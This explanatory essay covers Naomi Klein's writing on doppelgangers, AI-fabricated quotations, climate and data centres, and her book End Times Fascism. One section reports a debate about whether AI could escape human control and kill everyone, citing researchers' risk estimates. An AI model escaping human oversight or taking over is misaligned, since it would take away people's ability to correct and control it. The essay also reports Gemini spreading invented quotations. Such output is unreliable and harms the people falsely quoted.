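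Klein tells this story at the start of *Doppelganger*. Wolf had once written about women's bodies and Klein about corporations. But in 2007 Wolf published *The End of America*, on how free societies become dictatorships, and she later turned to abuses of power during emergencies. Klein felt she was reading "a parody of The Shock Doctrine" with the facts removed. When Klein wrote about schemes to cool the planet by dimming the sun, she read dozens of scientific papers and got into two closed conferences. Wolf photographed clouds and suggested that NASA was spraying the sky with aluminium. Wolf also decided that the Green New Deal, the climate and jobs programme Klein supported, was a plot by bankers to seize power under cover of the climate emergency.

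The last of these should worry Klein's readers, because it follows the shock doctrine exactly, and anyone can fit that pattern to almost any event. The documents and interviews distinguish the two Naomis, and a reader who knows only the theory can't tell them apart.

The confusion became much worse in the pandemic. Wolf claimed in a popular video that vaccine passports, the phone apps that proved a person had been vaccinated, would let the government listen to conversations in people's living rooms. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, then had her on his online show dozens of times. Many people thought Klein was responsible. In a television interview, Laura Flanders' *Naomi Klein Tackling the Doppelganger Disinformation Lies* (2023), Klein said that software was adding to the problem because it registered how often the two names appeared together and mixed up what each woman had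 done.

Klein began listening to Bannon's show to find out what had happened to Wolf. Wolf had entered what Klein calls the "mirror world", which *Seeing double* (Klein, 2024) identifies as the realm of conspiracy theories, the alt-right and the wellness right. On the podcast, Klein said that people there "get the facts wrong, but the feelings right". Her example is the vaccine app. People have good reason to dislike having their phones tracked, and Wolf and Bannon directed all of that unease at one app that could not do what they said. Their listeners could refuse the app and feel safe, while the companies actually collecting their location continued to do so.

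Liberals had replied with a joke, "wait till they hear about cell phones", which Klein thinks she may have reposted. She came to regret the joke, which implied that everyone had accepted being tracked and left Bannon as one of the few people who seemed to mind. She argues that the right takes up issues that the left stops talking about, and that the way to win people back is to offer them something real. People angry at drug companies, for example, might support adding medicines to Canada's public health system.

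This probably overstates how persuasive the left can be. Klein says that Bannon took free trade from the left in 2016, but Bernie Sanders was campaigning loudly against the same trade deals that year, so silence cannot be the whole explanation. Scotland and Wales already provide free prescriptions, and people there protested against the vaccines too.

*Doppelganger* is also about digital doubles, which are versions of a person that are built from their data, online profile or AI imitation and that they do not control. People choose what goes on their own profiles, but others decide how to read and reuse them. Technology companies hold a second version made from old accounts, searches and purchases. Klein compares this one to a golem, the clay figure that comes to life in Jewish legend, "lumbering around the internet". AI can now add a third version, an imitation of the person that talks.

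The comparison is vivid, but it groups very different problems. A privacy law could make a company delete the data it holds, and a law against impersonation could cover a fake video. Neither law would stop people from confusing Klein with Wolf, a real person who is entitled to use her own name and write books.

Reviewers mostly liked the book. The novelist and technology critic Doctorow (2023), in *Naomi Klein's "Doppelganger"*, called it "very odd" and "very, very good". Project Syndicate's *The Ideological Looking Glass* praised its insights into "digital dystopia". The Australian news site Crikey treated it as a book about the digital revolution, but moved the scene in the toilet to the pandemic and had the women discussing a truckers' blockade. According to WNYC Studios' *Naomi Klein's Trip to the Mirror World*, a television host called Klein by Wolf's name while interviewing her. Wolf,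 also heard in the programme, said she had lost her old life as a feminist commentator "for telling the truth" about vaccine injuries.

### A fabricated quotation

On 30 July 2026 Amy Goodman, the host of Democracy Now!, read out a statement falsely attributed to Klein and addressed to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It accused him of taking all of humanity's writing without consent or payment: "You are strip-mining it and selling it back at a markup." The words came from a graphic spreading online, which had an AI-generated picture of Klein and Altman and an invented quotation for each.

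Goodman corrected the mistake the next day with Klein as her guest, in Democracy Now!'s *Digital Doppelgangers* (2026). Klein said the text recombined things she had really said and had fooled many of her closest friends and colleagues. She thought it was hers when she first saw it. People who knew her work could often tell that Wolf's claims were out of character for Klein, but this quotation matched her opinions, so they had no reason to doubt it.

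That morning Klein had searched for "theft tech", a phrase she knew she had borrowed from Astra Taylor. Google's Gemini, an AI model, directed her to other AI-generated pages containing the false quotation. She called this a feedback loop. A fake spreads until a respected programme repeats it, and search tools then have more pages to offer the next person who checks.

Digital doubles have caused other public figures more trouble. Varoufakis (2026), in *I'm watching myself on YouTube saying things I would never say*, describes hundreds of videos that use his face and a synthetic copy of his voice. Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, argues that technology companies now rule their users like feudal lords, and after his initial rage he wondered whether the fakes had proved him right. Klein interviewed him about the videos and told Goodman that *Doppelganger* had "predicted this very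 future". That slightly overstates it, since deepfakes were several years old when the book came out, but she did foresee that they would become a problem for ordinary working writers.

Joshi (2026), in *How to breathe air when we're drowning in big tech's slop*, wrote about an invented quotation attributed to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, that critics of the industry had passed around. Joshi shares their concerns about how much water data centres use, but thought the quotation helped people who dismiss such concerns as fake.

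Klein wants the law to require companies to label AI-generated work. A label might have stopped some people from sharing the graphic, but it would have disappeared as soon as anyone copied out the words, and Goodman was reading them aloud. Asking Klein would have worked better than a label. Older journalistic habits still catch these errors when someone follows them, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Did I Really Say That* shows. A reporter checked the newsletter of Peter Vandermeersch, a journalism fellow at the publisher Mediahuis, and found AI-generated or otherwise invented quotations in 15 of its 53 posts. His employer suspended him.

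### The first column on AI

Klein began writing about generative AI three years before the false quotation and a few months before *Doppelganger* came out. In spring 2023 Guardian US, the American edition of the British newspaper, made her a regular columnist. UBC Geography, her university department, announced that she would write monthly essays on subjects from climate change to technology. The first essay, about AI, appeared on 8 May.

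Her column was about the word "hallucination", the usual term for false output that an AI model presents as fact. *AI's Greatest Lie* (Romero, 2023), a sympathetic commentary published four days later, summarises her argument. Klein thought the word flattered the industry, because it admits a fault while suggesting that the machine has something like a human mind. She wrote that the people who were really hallucinating were the executives who promised that AI would end poverty and solve climate change. She expected AI to dispossess people further under an economic system built to extract wealth.

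Klein's economic argument would hold even if a model did everything its makers promised, because most of the gains could still go to its owners. But calling the promises hallucinations treats them all as equally unreal, when some are forecasts about what the software will be able to do and others are about who will benefit.

Klein also reads too much into the word "hallucination". People say a computer has a memory without believing that it remembers as a person does, and "hallucination" has become the same sort of dead metaphor. EFF, an American digital-rights group, uses it as a plain name for false output, and has had to correct invented quotations of its own. The alternatives Klein suggested, "algorithmic junk" and "glitches", are no more accurate. A glitch is an occasional fault in a machine that otherwise works properly, whereas a language model produces both true and false sentences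 by predicting likely text.

Users need some word for errors like those Gemini made when a writer for The Nation (2026) asked it who had spoken certain lines at a rally in St Paul, Minnesota. Gemini named Bruce Springsteen, then changed its answer to Bernie Sanders. When the writer said that this was wrong too, it apologised and credited the lines to Naomi Klein, who had not been in St Paul.

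## Climate justice at UBC and the case against the AI build-out

### The Centre for Climate Justice

By the time Klein wrote her first column on AI, climate policy had been her main job for almost two years. In June 2021 the University of British Columbia (UBC), in Vancouver, announced that she would join its geography department that September as the first Faculty of Arts Chair in Climate Justice. Climate justice is the view that climate policy must also address who caused the harm, who suffers it and who pays. Klein told the National Observer, a Canadian news site, that she had wanted to make climate her "full-time focus". UBC had declared a climate emergency, and she hoped to help it work out what that meant in practice.

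Klein's job included building a Centre for Climate Justice inside the department. UBC (2021) promised that the centre would use the university's skills to help people already working for environmental justice. This was unusual, since research centres don't usually take a side before their research begins. Klein wanted the centre to design policies for an economy without fossil fuels. For example, architecture students might work out how to combine climate measures with affordable housing, and Indigenous scholars how to combine them with Land Back, the movement to return land to Indigenous peoples. She said she would help to lead the centre but was "not going to be the leader", and she is now its co-director.

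Some sources call Klein a professor and others an associate professor. Her academic rank is associate professor, and her post is called "UBC Professor of Climate Justice". Her UBC staff profile lists both, but the Centre for Climate Justice's page lists only the post, which makes her sound more senior than she is.

In the profile, Klein describes her research as a search for "a kind of inverse shock doctrine", meaning ways to use a large shock to strengthen democratic and economic rights and protect nature. Her main interests at UBC are Indigenous land rights, care work and migrant rights. AI has since become part of the programme. In March 2026 the centre advertised *Empire of AI*, a public conversation between Klein and the journalist Karen Hao, named after Hao's critical history of OpenAI.

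### The AI Now interview

A month before that event, Klein explained in an interview why she thinks the AI industry's growth is incompatible with climate policy (Klein, 2026). The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, published the interview in *Reframing Impact* ahead of an international AI summit in India. Klein limited her argument to generative AI, especially the largest language models.

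She began with the race among countries and among companies, which all collect the same data and build much the same data centres. "Everyone is duplicating," she said, and called the result an unimaginable waste of resources. She also thought the race had made the companies abandon their climate promises. Google's figures support this. The company reported in 2024 that its emissions had risen 48 per cent since 2019, and gave the electricity used by data centres as a main reason.

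Duplication is a normal result of competition, though, and competition has pushed down the price of AI very quickly and kept any one company from controlling the technology. A single shared model would need less electricity, but somebody would have to own it. In 2020 Klein suggested that the internet could be a public utility. She made no such proposal for AI here, so it is unclear what she would replace this competition with.

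Klein thinks AI rescued the fossil fuel industry just as solar power was becoming cheaper than gas and large Asian economies were getting serious about renewables. She said Donald Trump can repeal climate rules but can't create new markets for oil and gas companies, and that AI has done that for him. She described technology companies, fossil fuel companies and the state as a "three-legged stool".

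NationofChange's campaigning article *10 reasons to resist AI* (2026) lists three gas-fired power plants for a Meta data centre in Louisiana and a US Oracle site that will run entirely on fossil fuels. Klein's own example was Elon Musk, once the world's best-known green entrepreneur. His company xAI ran gas turbines beside its Memphis data centre before it had a permit for them.

The worldwide figures are less dramatic. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, estimated in April 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total. It expected them to use about 945 a year by 2030, with renewables supplying roughly half of the increase and gas and coal most of the rest. NationofChange puts the 2026 total at about 1,000 terawatt-hours, more than the IEA expected for 2030.

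The IEA projects that data centres will account for about a tenth of the growth in the world's electricity demand up to 2030 but nearly half of the growth in the United States, so Klein's argument fits the United States much better than the world as a whole. World gas consumption reached a record in 2024, so the gas market was not collapsing before AI came along, either. Her Canadian example is also doubtful. She said that Asia had turned out to be less interested in Canada's liquefied natural gas than the industry had hoped, so Canadians were now talking about data centres to justify the terminals. But the country's first large export terminal, at Kitimat in British Columbia, began shipping to Asia in mid-2025, and several of its owners are Asian energy companies.

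Klein argued that the world can either get off fossil fuels in time to limit warming to perhaps two degrees or build a "parallel world covered in data centers", but not both. Data centres use 3 per cent of the world's electricity, which is too little to force that choice. Her argument would have been stronger if she had focused on how long gas plants last, because one that opens in Louisiana in the late 2020s could still be running in the 2050s, whatever has happened to AI by then.

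She then claimed that the companies had built far more than their customers wanted. "The market is not liking their product," she said. She argued that people enjoyed ChatGPT when it was free or cheap but would not pay its full cost, and that businesses were not seeing the savings they had been promised. So the companies turned to governments, which she called "marks", because officials afraid of being left behind will buy faulty technology.

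The first part of this has aged badly, because it is now hard to describe AI as a product without a market. More than a billion people use it. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees in the US House of Representatives reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap and worked well. The products have also improved a great deal. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project at least as well as a human professional. The best agent managed 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its newest model thirteen months later, though a client would still reject most of the work.

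Klein may yet be right that customers will never pay enough to cover the cost. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent. Reuters reported that investors were worried about how the industry was financing itself and what it would earn. The economist Jason Furman wrote that month that the signs of productivity gains from AI were "debatable and not large". Cheap Chinese models also give American companies a reason not to pay more.

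Governments can't fill the gap as customers. Even the Pentagon's AI contracts of 2025 were tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that the largest technology companies were spending, mostly on data centres. Governments help more through permits and tax exemptions than through purchases, so Klein is right that they support the industry but wrong about how.

Klein thinks AI could help with medical research, using renewable power efficiently and keeping endangered languages alive, provided that the systems are small and people choose their data carefully. She complained that governments were cutting the university research that produces such data. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, supports her argument because it was trained on a public database that scientists had been filling since 1971.

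However, it is getting harder to separate small, useful systems from large, wasteful ones. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models, with help from specialised models, had designed new proteins, some of which bound to their targets in laboratory tests. If the big models turn out to be good at medical research too, Klein would have to weigh their benefits against their emissions, which she avoids in her current argument.

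### End Times Fascism

*End Times Fascism*, which came out on 15 September 2026, began as an essay that Klein and Astra Taylor published in *The Guardian* in April 2025. Klein's UBC profile credits her with 75 per cent of the essay and Taylor with 25 per cent. *The Shock Doctrine* describes the powerful mostly taking advantage of disasters, but now they are "simultaneously provoking, planning and seeking to profit off apocalypse", according to a passage quoted in *Naomi Klein & Astra Taylor*, the page for a Laura Flanders interview.

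End times fascism is Klein and Taylor's name for a far-right alliance that expects collapse and plans for its own group to survive it. In *Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor*, an interview by Irfan and Ferber for the British magazine *Prospect*, Taylor described three "bunkers". Religious end-timers lobby for wars in the Middle East because they believe these will fulfil biblical prophecy. Ethnonationalists treat immigration as a threat to their civilisation's existence, and Klein added that their bunker is the nation itself. In the third group, the technology right, some are buying private islands or planning to leave for Mars, and others look forward to a machine that will take over from humanity.

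Klein traces fascism's methods back to the colonies and does not see it as a freak event in 1930s Europe. She told Alvarez (2026), in *'They will cause Armageddon unless we stop them'*, that fascism is "capitalism's worst mood", which surges when a crisis coincides with a threat of radical change from below. The fascists of the 1930s promised their followers a glorious age after the violence, but she thinks today's are new in offering no future. She told Democracy Now! in May 2025 that they are "actively betting against the future".

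The threat from below is the weak part of this explanation. Italy had mass factory occupations shortly before Mussolini took power. In the United States in 2024, fewer than one worker in ten belonged to a union, and the left was not close to taking power. Either a much smaller threat is now enough to trigger fascism, or something else triggered it this time.

Klein and Taylor give several reasons for counting AI developers as part of the alliance. One is that the companies are racing to build systems that will eliminate jobs and use up land, water and power. Another is that their own executives say AI might destroy humanity. Taylor paraphrased their estimates of the risk to Alvarez: "There's a 10% chance or there's a 25% chance." A third is that they promise paradise afterwards. In The Intercept's *Apocalypse Now* (2026), Klein compared Sam Altman, who she said was "summoning a digital god",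 with Trump, who had shared a video of Gaza rebuilt as a resort. She argued that both were telling people to accept a catastrophe because a golden city would follow.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. The comparison with Gaza identifies a real habit of argument, in which the size of the promised benefit excuses any present harm. But the best-known use of "digital god" is Musk's accusation in 2023 that Google's co-founder Larry Page wanted to build one. The odds are even weaker evidence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was arguing for precautions when he said in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly". One can reasonably call it reckless to build something while believing that, but the belief does not show that the builder is looking forward to the disaster, as members of this alliance supposedly are.

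Taylor said in *Modern-Day Fascism Isn't a Rerun* (Goodman, 2026) that resistance has to come from "a desire to stay here on Earth, to commit to this place". In the book, she and Klein borrow the Yiddish word *doikayt*, or "hereness", from the Jewish Labor Bund, a socialist movement founded in the Russian Empire whose members wanted to fight for their rights where they already lived. Klein and Taylor interview people who they think are practising it, including opponents of Musk's data centre in Memphis, Minnesotans who protected immigrants from federal agents, and organisers of Zohran Mamdani's campaign for mayor of New York.

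Pothast (2026), in *The end times will continue (until morale improves)*, found the book "earnestly hopeful" and liked its respect for ordinary pleasure, though she noted that Klein and Taylor had written it somewhat hastily. She also repeated an incorrect claim from the activists' side that protesters in Venice had derailed Jeff Bezos's wedding. They got one of the parties moved, but he still married there.

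The least favorable review, Lee's (2026) *Can We Survive Naomi Klein's Depiction of 'End Times Fascism'?*, appeared in *The Texas Observer*, a magazine that shares much of the book's politics. Lee thought the section on AI supported the thesis best. She found the links to anti-immigrant movements weaker, and complained that Klein and Taylor had failed to tie so many different groups back to Trump and the government. She argued that if readers can't tell whom to resist, it becomes harder to hold anyone to account. This is a fair criticism of a book about an alliance. An evangelical lobbying for war and a billionaire buying an island may both expect the world to end, but that does not show they are working together.

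Much of the argument about the book is about its title. Pothast reports that a *New York Times* interviewer spent most of his time asking whether the word "fascism" would put off the people Klein needs to persuade. Pothast thinks such questions are a way to avoid the book. McManus took the word more seriously in *Boom, Boom, Boom…A Review of Klein and Taylor's End Times Fascism*. He judged the book generally sharp and better informed by the scholarship than most that use the term, but he counted its treatment of fascism among its weak points.

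Klein and Taylor take their definition of classical fascism from the historian Robert Paxton, who says it requires "a mass based party of committed nationalist militants" working with traditional elites. AI executives could be those elites, but they don't have a mass party, and several of their companies sell to any country that will buy. Klein and Taylor answer that fascism changes with its circumstances and that they are describing a sequel. But without the party and the nationalism, the definition hardly distinguishes fascists from other rich people with harmful plans.

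### Whether AI could escape human control

The book appeared during a public argument about whether AI might kill everyone. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us by the end of the decade". Goodman read his words at the start of her interview with Klein and Taylor.

Klein answered with what she called "a new theory". Summing up her remarks on the programme, Klein (2026) wrote on Substack the next day that AI companies really had unleashed a killer monster that had slipped their control, but "the monster is human. And it's the President of the United States." This is a joke about the industry's political allies, in which she neither accepts nor rejects the possibility that an AI system could escape. A few days later she told The Intercept that the story of paradise after disaster leads people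 "to not fear what we should fear". In October she told Irfan and Ferber that AI, like nuclear weapons and climate change, was one of the "real planetary-scale risks" that earlier fascists had not known, but she did not say whether she meant the machines or their owners.

Many researchers fear that AI will escape human control and want to prevent it. Coxon left his job over it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, urged safety-minded staff in October 2026 to leave the leading companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed, although he puts the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. He considers current models low-risk. Klein and Taylor direct their charge at "tech accelerationists", who welcome a machine takeover, and none of these people fits that description. But Taylor treats estimates of catastrophe as a symptom of the ideology,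 and that test doesn't distinguish Hubinger from people who welcome a takeover.

The distinction matters for the campaign Klein wants to build, because people who are frightened of AI are potential allies. A former manager of Mamdani's campaign makes this case in *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The former manager argues that any law that meaningfully reduces the risk of extinction will also reduce the companies' profits, so the safety movement shares the populist left's fight against corporate power.

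Others on Klein's side disagree about extinction risk from AI. AI Now's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, separates real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims", according to the AI Now Institute's *Press Archives*. Bernie Sanders, by contrast, introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI. Klein has ties to both. She gave AI Now its interview on climate, and Common Dreams' *Naomi Klein, Bernie Sanders, and Ro Khanna Roundtable Explores Future of AI* identifies her as a fellow of the Sanders Institute, which the senator's wife and son helped found.

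### Outsourcing thought and resisting the industry

In October 2026 Klein spoke at the People's AI Assembly, a meeting of AI industry critics. The other speakers included Mayor Mamdani of New York, the novelist Arundhati Roy, and Lina Khan, who had run the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator. The audience spilled onto the balconies, according to a Coda Story report that the AI Now Institute quotes.

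That month Klein also told Democracy Now! that the state was now outsourcing thought, after outsourcing so much else. An episode in Australia the year before fits her description. The government had paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 for a report on its welfare system. Deloitte used a language model for some of the work, and the report contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic spotted the errors, and Deloitte refunded part of the fee.

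The state had delegated its thinking to a contractor, which delegated some of it to AI, and nobody along the way had checked the work. Klein's complaint is strongest in cases like this, where officials remain responsible for a decision they no longer understand. It is weaker as a description of the technology. In February she had contrasted people thinking together with a "sycophant machine" that repeats what others have already said, but in November work with AI produced the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

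On the same programme, Taylor warned that "circular" debt, in which AI companies and their suppliers finance one another, could cause a crisis like that of 2008. If that happens, she said, she and Klein want the public to demand a transformation of public services, as Americans did in the 1930s. This is the inverse shock doctrine described in Klein's UBC profile. It also follows Milton Friedman's advice to have ideas ready before a crisis, though Klein and Taylor would need to win elections to carry out theirs.

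Klein told Democracy Now! that resistance to AI takes many forms but is "really a resistance to oligarch power". She had told AI Now in February that it was the most unifying struggle she had ever seen, able to bring workers and environmentalists together across party lines. Local votes on 3 November 2026 gave her some evidence for this. By CNBC's count, voters in ten American states had 41 local measures on data centres on their ballots, and the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota.

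The campaigners were mostly concerned about local problems rather than oligarchy. Capital B, an American news site, reported that they talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Klein expects a movement to begin this way, with people defending places they love, and she pointed to the Northern Gateway pipeline in Canada, which Indigenous communities helped to stop. But a pipeline has to cross particular land, and those communities could block it in court, whereas a company that loses a vote on a data centre can look for another town.
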